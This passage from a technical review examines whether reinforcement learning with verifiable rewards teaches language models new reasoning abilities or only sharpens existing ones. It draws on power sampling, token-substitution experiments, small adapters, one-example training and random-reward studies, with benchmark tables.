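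*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a modified GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling 1,024 answers per problem. On 8% of problems, ordinary GRPO never succeeded and the modified version succeeded up to 40% of the time. The reverse was true for 3%. The modified version was also slightly less reliable on some problems that ordinary GRPO solved every time, so the gain at k = 1 was smaller.

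*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports a similar trade with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model. The paper's variant, GRPO-N, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 16.7% to 26.7% (from five problems to eight), while pass@1 barely changed. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) started from a 7B distilled model that already scored highly, and reports gains of about one point or less at the largest k.

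A method can outperform GRPO at large k without outperforming the base model, just by losing less of the base model's performance. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examined this with a method that first samples the base model, then protects the problems that model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from keeping those problems solvable. The experiments covered only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, but they suggest that much of the narrowing is avoidable and comes from how the training treats difficult problems.

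## Matching the trained model without reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviours more probable, any method that raises the same probabilities should give the same gains. Researchers have tested this by changing how they sample from the base model, by copying the trained model's word choices into the base model's answers, and by fitting a very small addition to the base model. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems and models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

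### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed a method that needs no training, no verifier and no example problems. The method samples complete answers in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the answer and α is usually 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 2⁴, or 16, times as likely. Sampling from this new distribution, called the power distribution, improves accuracy if the base model's likelier answers are more often correct.

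Lowering the temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it raises the probability of each next token to a power without accounting for what can follow. Suppose an answer can begin with token A, which has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer, or token B, which has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each. At α = 4, the answer after A has a weight of 0.4⁴, or 0.0256, and the three answers after B have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2⁴, or 0.0048. The power distribution therefore begins with A 84% of the time. Lowering the temperature instead gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so the answer begins with A only 16% of the time. Karan and Du argue that this difference matters for reasoning, because a token can have a high probability but lead only to continuations that are each unlikely.

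Sampling exactly from the power distribution would mean adding up p^α over every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that only compares two texts at a time, so that the unknown total cancels. It works as follows:

1. Write the first 192 tokens with the base model at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
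3. Divide the new text's p^α by the old text's, and multiply by a correction for how readily the rewriting step produces each text from the other.
4. Accept the new text if the result is 1 or more. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the result, and keep the old text if it is not accepted.
5. After ten rewrites, add the next 192 tokens and repeat from step 2 until the answer is complete.

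If we ignore the correction, a rewrite half as likely as the current text has a 1 in 16 chance of being accepted. The procedure is guaranteed to approach the power distribution with enough rewrites, but ten per block may not be enough.

Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO models trained on MATH problems. The Phi model was already instruction-tuned. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, which the GRPO training did not cover. Each score is the percentage of problems solved with one answer:

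| Base model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
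| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500. Low temperature alone achieved 54% to 67% of it, so a standard sampling setting could provide much of what GRPO added on this benchmark. The Phi results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that training run barely improved the model on MATH500 and made it worse at programming, which contributed to power sampling's 60-point lead on HumanEval.

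The method saves computation in training but uses more each time someone runs the model. At the average answer length of 679 tokens, Karan and Du calculate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiple grows in proportion to answer length, so with the same settings, an answer ten times as long would require generating about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A more efficient sampler in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) is typically 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than ordinary decoding.

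It is also doubtful that these methods really sample from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that as α rises, the Metropolis–Hastings version becomes a hill climber, accepting almost only rewrites that are more likely than the current text. They largely reproduced the gains of a related sampler with a simpler procedure that writes several answers in parallel and regularly replaces the less likely ones with copies of the most likely. When they trained a model to match the power distribution more closely, the gains were inconsistent and depended on the model and task. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from finding likely answers, not from matching the exact distribution.

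The benefit of power sampling mostly disappears on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it beat always choosing the most likely token in only one of four comparisons, by less than half a point. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

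Even on MATH-500, the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling achieved only 18% to 27% of the reinforcement learning gain across three models. Their results differ from Karan and Du's partly because they measured gains from a base model already sampled at a temperature of 0.6. But when Karan and Du's Qwen results are measured from Karan and Du's own low-temperature scores, power sampling still closes 61% to 70% of the gap to GRPO, so the choice of models and training runs probably matters too.

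### Likely answers and correct answers

The formula for training under a KL penalty is the base probability p times exp(reward/β). Talwar and colleagues point out that with a reward of β × (α − 1) × log p, this becomes p × p^(α−1), which is p^α. Sampling from the power distribution is therefore equivalent to ideal reinforcement learning that rewards outputs for being likely under the base model instead of for being correct, which explains why power sampling can fail.

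The two rewards can have opposite effects on the probability of a right answer. If the base model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and one right answer 40% of the time, the power distribution with α = 4 reduces the probability of the right answer to 16%, while a 0/1 reward for correctness with a beta of 0.1 raises it above 99.9%.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two rewards directly by training the same models with each. By "sharpening" they mean only the kind that favours likely answers and uses no information about correctness. This is narrower than the sharpening view, which allows a reward for correctness to select among the base model's behaviours. Their three base models were all instruction-tuned. They also tested power sampling and beam search, which keeps the four most likely partial answers as it writes. These are their pass@1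 scores in per cent (HMMT is another mathematics competition):

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.3 | 38.2 | 29.5 | 9.4 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 44.8 | 30.0 | 6.7 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 46.3 | 27.6 | 6.9 |
| Trained for likelihood, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 13.6 |
| Trained for likelihood, final checkpoint | 19.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
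| Trained for correctness, final checkpoint | 66.9 | 51.5 | 40.9 | 16.6 |

On MATH500, beam search and power sampling came close to training for correctness with the Qwen model, and beam search did slightly better. On the competition sets neither gave a useful gain, while training for correctness raised AIME accuracy by 11 points. Training for likelihood helped at first and then collapsed. Stopping at the best checkpoint avoids the collapse, but choosing that checkpoint requires problems with known answers, so the method ends up using some of the information it was supposed to do without.

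The collapse happens because each extra token can only lower an answer's probability, which favours short answers. A ten-token reply with an average probability of 0.8 per token has a probability of about 11%, while a careful 300-token solution at 0.98 per token has about 0.2%. Training for likelihood made answers steadily shorter while the reward kept rising, so the problem was the objective rather than the optimiser.

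When Mittal and colleagues computed likelihood over a fixed number of tokens, the collapse disappeared, and the final MATH500 scores were 60.0% for Qwen and 44.5% for Llama. Training for correctness under the same conditions reached 65.8% and 50.6%. Length therefore explains the instability, but a gap of about 6 points remains. On Minerva, the fixed-length results were much closer, and likelihood scored a point higher than correctness for Llama.

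The power sampling scores at α = 4 may be too low, which makes the comparison with them less certain. At α = 1 the sampler should reproduce the base model, but it scored 47.7% on MATH500 and 22.4% on AIME 2024, while the base model scored 58.3% and 29.5%. Some difference in the implementation or settings seems to have lowered the sampler's scores.

The comparison shows fairly clearly that a reward for correctness adds something that likelihood alone does not provide, but not that the reward created an ability. In the example with two answers, the base model already gave the right answer 40% of the time, and the reward only identified which of the two to favour. Training for likelihood also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved within 16 attempts from 45.6% to 60.0% at its best checkpoint, compared with 66.7% for the final model trained for correctness. Much of the increase from 45.6%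 to 66.7% therefore didn't depend on rewarding correct answers.

### The tokens that training changes

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few positions where the next token is uncertain. Reinforcement learning changes the model in similar places. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had base models answer MATH-500 problems, then checked which token the trained model ranked first at every position, given the same preceding text. They used four pairs of models, one built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, two on Qwen2.5-7B and one on Qwen3-4B.

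The base and trained models' top choices for the next token differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was usually the base model's second or third, and it fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of all positions. Entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 8 to 13 times as high at the positions where they differed as at the others.

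Akgül and colleagues then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, and the base model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. They present this as evidence that the few changed tokens cause the whole gain. However, the match is nearly true by definition, because both models always output their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's own answer. The small number of corrections needed is the informative result.

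In their next test, they substituted the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, without looking at where the models disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's accuracy for one of the 7B pairs, came close for the other, and considerably improved accuracy for the remaining two pairs. The base model's uncertainty therefore indicates where many of the important decisions occur, though the trained model still had to supply the right token.

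Zhang and colleagues tried a less circular form of substitution on the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025. Both models read the text so far, and whenever their top choices differed, the next token came from the trained model. Everywhere else the decoder sampled from the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, at a temperature of 0.6. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and this was enough for 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. They also ran several controls to find out what the borrowed tokens contributed:

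| Condition | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 |
| Base model forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening, with the base model's top token at each disagreement | 14.7 |
| Trained model's top token at each disagreement | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The trained model usually opens with "Alright", and giving the base model that single word produced about a third of the gain. This is good evidence for sharpening, because one ordinary word in a prompt can't have taught the model any mathematics. The later tokens added more, about 5 points beyond the opening. Most of that came from the particular tokens the trained model chose, since using the base model's top token at the same positions added only 1.5 points.

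Copying the trained model's visible habits did not work either. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting the word by a fixed rule made the base model worse. Of the substitutions in successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were words such as "Alright" and "Wait". Nobody has yet found a working rule for making these substitutions without using the trained model.

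### An adapter fitted on 100 problems

Akgül and colleagues also tested whether the change made by reinforcement learning can be reproduced with few parameters. They froze the base model and attached a low-rank adapter, a set of small matrices that adjust the network's calculations. The adapters had between 0.27% and 0.49% as many parameters as the models. The team had the trained model answer 100 random problems, then fitted the adapter to reproduce the trained model's probabilities for each next token. For all four pairs of base and trained models, the adapted base model matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base model scored 23.3% on MATH-500, the trained model 49.2% and the adapted model 49.5%. A smaller adapter, with 0.04% as many parameters as the model, reached 48.2%.

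The adapter was trained on 100 problems to copy an improvement that reinforcement learning had already produced, using about 8,000 problems in the case of the Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO. The result therefore doesn't show that 100 problems are enough to discover the improvement. The adapter's training also used far more information than a verifier would provide, namely the trained model's probabilities for the 64 most likely tokens at every position. This is in effect distillation, which Yue and colleagues regard as a way of adding reasoning patterns that a base model lacks. The adapter's small size shows that the change is easy to store once it has been found. That would count against a new ability only if we also knew that new abilities require larger adapters, which the experiment did not test.

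A second method from the same team, ReasonMaxxer, avoids this problem because it does not copy a trained model. It samples 20 answers from the base model to each of 150 problems, keeps 50 that have both right and wrong answers, and trains an adapter on their 1,000 answers. At high-entropy positions, training raises the probability of tokens in correct answers and lowers it for tokens in wrong ones. At other positions, a penalty keeps the model close to the base model.

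ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.8% to 50.2% on MATH-500, slightly above the 49.6% of the SimpleRL-Zoo model, which was trained with GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B it reached 70.6%, above SimpleRL-Zoo's 65.6% but below the 73.2% of Open-Reasoner-Zero, another model trained with reinforcement learning. The team reports a cost of $4 to $25 per model, compared with hundreds or thousands of dollars for most of the reinforcement learning runs, though many of the costs for those runs are estimates.

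This is stronger evidence for the sharpening view than the imitation experiment, because the untrained model generated everything the adapter reinforced, in 20 samples per problem. Calling the method free of reinforcement learning is a slight overstatement, since it still uses a verifier and weights each answer by the same advantage formula as GRPO. But it leaves out the repeated sampling from an improving model, which is where one would expect any new behaviour to develop.

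Some of the comparisons are also doubtful. One of the trained models, built on Qwen3-4B, scored 5.0% on AMC 2023, while its base model scored 21.6%. A drop that large suggests that the prompt or the answer-checking did not suit the trained model, and its low score makes ReasonMaxxer's 47.2% look better than it should.

### Whether a small edit can be a new ability

The token-level studies establish that training changes few choices and that each new choice was already plausible under the base model. The whole answer may still have been out of the base model's reach, because the probabilities of separate choices multiply. Suppose a solution depends on ten decisions and the base model makes each one correctly 20% of the time. Every correct choice could be the model's second most likely option, yet it would get all ten right only about once in ten million attempts. A trained model that made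 each choice correctly 95% of the time would succeed in about 60% of attempts. If ability means what a model can do within a feasible number of samples, this would be a new ability, even if the ten decisions made up only 1% of a 1,000-token answer.

A single token can also affect everything after it. In the substitution experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model wrote 96% of the tokens, but the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the 3,248 it averaged alone. The trained model supplied the other 4%, or about 250 tokens per answer. The probability that the base model would choose all of those tokens itself is the product of about 250 probabilities, which could be very small. But that product would greatly understate the base model's chances of solving a problem, because many of the substitutions were paraphrases that may not have affected the result, and most problems can be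 solved in more than one way.

Repeated sampling measures those chances more directly. With 256 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and its trained version solved 61.4%. Training therefore did not increase the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, although the two models may have solved different ones. The mixed decoder solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not claim that reinforcement learning created solutions unavailable to the base model.

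## Training on one example and the information in a reward

The ReasonMaxxer adapter learned from 50 problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on only one, and for one small model this nearly matched training on more than a thousand. A single problem can teach very little mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from what the model already knew. The reward carries at most one bit per answer, but this does not so easily support the related argument that training has too little information to teach anything new.

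### One problem about a sail

In the problem, wind pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, and the task is to find the speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The constant is 1/256, so the speed is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The dataset gives 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

The main base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Qwen pretrained heavily on mathematics. It usually set the problem up correctly and was inconsistent only in calculating the cube root. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% were 12.8.

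Wang and colleagues copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight rollouts for each copy, for a total of 1,024 rollouts per step. They had found the problem by first training on a set of 1,209 problems and ranking each by how much the model's accuracy on it varied during training. The method therefore saves no computation, but the choice of problem was not critical. They also trained on each of 14 problems alone, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The other two, one with a wrong reference answer and one that was too hard, almost never produced a reward.

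These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. The Llama model, the distilled model and the last Qwen model had already been through further tuning after pretraining:

| Base model | Before | Sail problem only | All 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
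| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 58% |

On MATH500 alone, training raised the first model's score from 36.0% to 72.8% with the sail problem and to 73.6% with the full set. Training on one problem came close to training on the full set only for the two models that Qwen had specialised in mathematics and not tuned further. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B and the distilled model needed 16 problems to reach about 90% or more of the full set's gain. The team also chose which checkpoint to report by its average on the test benchmarks, which slightly inflates the scores of all the trained models.

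### Gains after the problem is solved

Before step 100, the model was already answering the sail problem correctly almost every time, but its average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. When the model was trained on a geometry problem instead, its score rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, long after it had mastered that problem. The model didn't overfit the sail problem until after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts. Its reasoning on that problem then became a mixture of correct working and multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and it scored 74% on MATH500.

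Training continues to have an effect because the model still makes occasional mistakes. GRPO gives no signal when every rollout in a group is correct, but at 99% accuracy about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one wrong answer, which is roughly ten groups per step. In a group with a single mistake, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each correct answer gets +0.38. Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem then limits exploration, because training penalises any new style of reasoning that makes the model fail a problem it could already solve. They have not tested this directly.

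The mistakes continue partly because the training objective includes an entropy bonus, a term that rewards the model for being less certain about its next token. The team removed parts of the objective to see which of them produced the gain. Each figure is the best score during the run, in per cent, and the base model scored 36.0 and 6.7:

| Terms in the objective | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
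| Weight decay and KL penalty, no reward | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Reward only | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Reward, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty and entropy bonus | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Reward and entropy bonus | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4 | 8.8 |

The reward term (the policy gradient) produces nearly all of the gain by itself. Weight decay, which pulls the network's parameters towards zero, makes no clear difference. This distinguishes the result from grokking, in which a small network memorises its training data and generalises only much later, usually helped by weight decay.

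In the last row, twenty steps of training with the entropy bonus and no reward raised the MATH500 score by 27 points. Further steps made the output random, and the score fell to zero. A bonus for uncertainty gives the model no information about mathematics, so the base model's low score must have been partly due to something other than a lack of mathematical ability.

### How much of the gain is format

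Wang and colleagues measured this with a format-only reward, which is 1 if the verifier can find a final answer in the expected box and 0 if it cannot, whether or not the answer is right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem with each kind of reward:

| Benchmark | Before | Format-only reward | Reward for correctness | Share of gain from format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0 | 65.4 | 72.8 | 80% |
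| AMC 2023 | 28.1 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 67% |
| Minerva | 8.1 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 65% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 15.4 | 24% |
| Average of six | 17.6 | 29.2 | 35.0 | 67% |

Training on all 1,209 problems with a reward for format alone gave almost the same result, 65.0% on MATH500. About two-thirds of the average gain from one-example training therefore required no information about which answers were correct, though the share was much smaller on the hardest set in the table.

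"Format" here covers more than putting a box around an answer. When the team had a larger model judge whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the text, the base model scored 35.8%, almost the same as under the strict check, so it was rarely solving problems and just leaving out the box. Around 40% of its answers on MATH500 ended in repetition, and many of those probably never reached an answer. By step 60 of training on the sail problem, 97% of answers had a box and accuracy was 69.8%, and the next 1,800 steps added 4.2 points.

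A worked example in the prompt has a similar effect without any training. The team showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the sail problem with a solution the model had generated, and its average score rose from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after training on the problem. The prompt thus produced 84% of the gain from training in the 7B model, but only 45% in the 1.5B model. The 7B result is hard to explain unless the model already had the ability and the usual prompt failed to bring it out.

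The 5.8 points that the format-only reward did not produce in the smaller model seem to depend on the model practising a solution with several steps. When the team trained on the cube root alone, the only step the model found difficult, the average reached 30.0%, less than a point above the format-only result. The reference answer also matters, but it need not be exact. Replacing 12.8 with the more accurate 12.7 changed little, but when the reference answer was 4, the model learned to give that answer and its best MATH500 score was only 57.0%.

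### Transfer to other sciences

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, asked whether one mathematics problem also improves answers in other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, straight from pretraining, for 140 steps on single problems from seven branches of mathematics. They also had stronger models write new problems that combine several sciences. The best of these asks how many photons of 400-nanometre light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. For comparison, they trained on the MATH training set and on LIMR, a selection of 1,389 problems from it. The scores are in per cent:

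| Condition | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average of eight subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| One prealgebra problem in the prompt | 22.3 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 40.3 | 19.4 |
| Trained on that problem | 38.0 | 17.4 | 12.2 | 51.7 | 29.2 |
| Trained on the DNA problem | 38.3 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 54.2 | 30.8 |
| Trained on LIMR | 38.0 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
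| Trained on MATH | 37.2 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 31.4 | 19.5 |

Training on a prealgebra problem can't teach a model biology, so the 47-point rise in biology must come from knowledge the model already had. Much of the rise is probably the same formatting effect. The biology questions are multiple choice, with at most about ten options, so the base model's 5.1% is lower than guessing would score. The base model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and one example in the prompt was enough to raise its score to 40.3%.

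Li and colleagues argue that a well-chosen problem is more useful than a large dataset because it exercises more skills, but their results support a weaker claim. In mathematics, models trained on a single problem scored almost the same as models trained on the large sets. The models trained on the large sets scored lower only in other subjects, where the team found that they had overfitted to mathematics. The single problem's higher average may therefore reflect harm from the larger sets as much as the quality of the problem.

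Like the sail problem, the DNA problem has a wrong reference answer. Its 30 bonds at 20 kilojoules per mole require 600 in total. Two photons supply only 598.5 by the problem's own figures, so the answer should be three, but the reference answer is two. Training on the best-performing problem in this study therefore rewarded a small mistake, which makes it even less likely that the model improved by learning the problem's content.

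### How many bits a reward carries

One-example training limits what the model can learn from the problems. A second argument limits what it can learn from the rewards. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, its 0/1 reward carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.08 bits when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A result that was almost certain in advance carries little news. A success at p = 0.01 does carry 6.6 bits when it occurs, but 99 times out of 100 it doesn't.

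H(p) is an upper limit on the information in a reward, and the useful information can be far lower. A reward decided by a coin toss carries one bit per answer, but that bit has nothing to do with mathematics. The limit is much higher for imitating written solutions, because every token is a separate piece of evidence. At half a bit per token, a 1,000-token solution would supply 500 bits, compared with at most one from a reward.

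*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and Thinking Machines, used this count to explain why low-rank adapters (LoRA) work well in reinforcement learning. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these adapters performed as well as training the whole network, even at very low rank. A rank-1 adapter changes each weight matrix by the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

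Schulman gives the example of a training run with about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the rewards carry at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that information. This explains why a small adapter is enough, but not whether what the adapter learns is new to the model.

### How small the learned change can be

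TinyLoRA takes the idea much further. It breaks each frozen weight matrix into its main input and output directions, mixes those directions with fixed random matrices, and trains only the strength of each mixture. Sharing these strengths across the network can reduce the trainable part to a single number. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), John Morris and colleagues report that a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters reached 91% on GSM8K after training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. GSM8K is an easy benchmark for such a model, so there was little left to learn.

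Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied TinyLoRA to harder tasks with Qwen3.5-4B. They did so in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary rank-64 adapter with reinforcement learning for 200 steps.
2. Train a TinyLoRA adapter of 3,984 numbers to match the first adapter's token probabilities on answers that the smaller one generates.
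3. Round every number to one of five values and compress the result.

The final updates took 7,726 bits for mathematics, 3,426 for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge and 7,987 for database queries, so each was under a kilobyte. They kept 84% to 97% of the full adapters' accuracy.

If an update can be described in few bits, its accuracy on the training problems guarantees a minimum accuracy on new ones. C bits can describe at most 2^C different updates, so the fewer the bits, the less likely it is that one of those updates fits the training problems by luck. The guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus a penalty, the main part of which is about √(0.69 × C / 2m), where m is the number of training problems. For mathematics, with 7,726 bits and 456,285 problems, this part is 7.7 percentage points. For an adapter of 3 million 16-bit numbers, it would exceed 600 points, so nothing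 would be guaranteed.

With 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's, depending on the field, so the gains do not come only from memorising answers to the training problems. Zhu and colleagues also infer that training gave the model new capabilities, but the bound doesn't show this. It compares average accuracy over single attempts, so it would also hold if training had only made rare correct answers common. The bound also applies only to new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

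The size of the final update also understates the search for it, which used a much larger adapter that the team compressed afterwards. When they ran reinforcement learning directly on the small adapter, the guarantees were 15% lower on average. The small adapter also reuses the base model's main directions, so a thousand bytes are enough to describe the change only for someone who already has the model's 4 billion parameters.

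Ye and colleagues report a related result for updates that were not small to begin with. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Every ten steps, they kept only the largest rank-1 component of the accumulated weight change. Rewards during training were clearly lower than in an ordinary run, but test accuracy was only slightly lower.

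When the team reduced the updates of finished models to rank 1, scores for general knowledge, safety and following instructions mostly fell by about 3 to 7 points, so the discarded part was useful. The full updates were not low-rank, since most of their magnitude lay outside the largest component. As an explanation, Ye and colleagues point out that each token contributes a rank-1 change to the gradient. This can't explain what is special about reinforcement learning, because it is true of any training method, including imitation, and a sum of many rank-1 changes can have any rank.

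### From little information to nothing new

The bit count supports the sharpening view only if having little information in the rewards means that the model learned nothing new. One problem with this inference is that small amounts of information per answer add up. A million rollouts can carry up to a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is about 20,000 words of plain text. Programmers have written working chess programs in under 2 kilobytes. Even at a low rate per answer, then, the rewards can carry enough information to specify a real procedure, provided that training lasts long enough and the success rate stays away from 0 and 1.

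Game-playing systems have learned a great deal from rewards that carry this little information. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from random parameters and learned Go from the rules and the results of 4.9 million games against itself. At one bit per game, the results carry at most about 600 kilobytes. With no pretraining to supply the skill, the program became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten one of the world's best players. Unlike standard RLVR, it searched ahead at every move and trained on what the search found, but the search added only computation, not outside information. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the result of every game, so by the strictest count the program received almost no outside information.

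A small update could bring out behaviours too rare to find by sampling the base model. Singling out a behaviour that the base model produces with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so ten bits are enough for a behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers, and twenty for one in a million. The 13 numbers in Morris's adapter hold 208 bits, which could in principle single out a behaviour so rare that no one would ever sample it. A network can't use its bits this efficiently. Even so, if ability means what the base model does within a feasible number of attempts, limiting an update to a few hundred bits does very little to limit the abilities it could add.

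One-example training is much better evidence, partly because the reward supplies so little information. The reward for the sail problem depends only on the rollout and the reference answer. Once the model has learned to give 12.8, further rewards add no information about the outside world, however many rollouts there are. The base model already gave that answer 6.3% of the time, so the answer carries only about 4 bits. Choosing the problem from 1,209 adds at most about 10 bits, and choosing the best of about 100 checkpoints adds about 7. The wording of the problem contains more information, but it doesn't include a method for solving competition geometry.

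If a model trained on a single problem improves at geometry, number theory and biology, the relevant knowledge almost certainly came from pretraining, because the verifier only checks whether the model's answer matches one number. In Go, by contrast, the rules generate an endless supply of new positions, so a program can discover strategies by playing.

However, the result applies only to the gain that one example reproduces. In the models with the strongest mathematical pretraining, training on one problem gave nearly all the gain of training on 1,209, and much of that gain came from learning to finish an answer. In the other models, the full set added between 0.8 and 7 points beyond the sail problem. Those extra points could come from further sharpening that needs more varied practice, or from something the models learned from the additional problems. A longer run on harder problems provides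 many more bits of information through its rewards, and one-example training can't show what a model does with them.

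## Training on random and wrong rewards

In one-example training, the reward still depends on the model's answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that dependence by rewarding answers at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. The large gains appeared mainly in one model family, and researchers disagree about their cause, so the result supports the sharpening view less strongly than it first appears to.

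### The rewards and the gains

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on a standard set of mathematics problems and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The base model scored 49.4%, and these are its gains after 300 steps:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
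| Wrong label | Matching a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting something in the answer box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-label reward, the team kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and then rewarded that answer. They suggest this could help because many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so largely correct reasoning can lead to them, and because only answers the verifier can read can be rewarded.

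The random reward worked more slowly than the others, reaching 65.0% at step 150. It also worked when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%. When the chance was zero, the model did not change because every rollout had the same reward.

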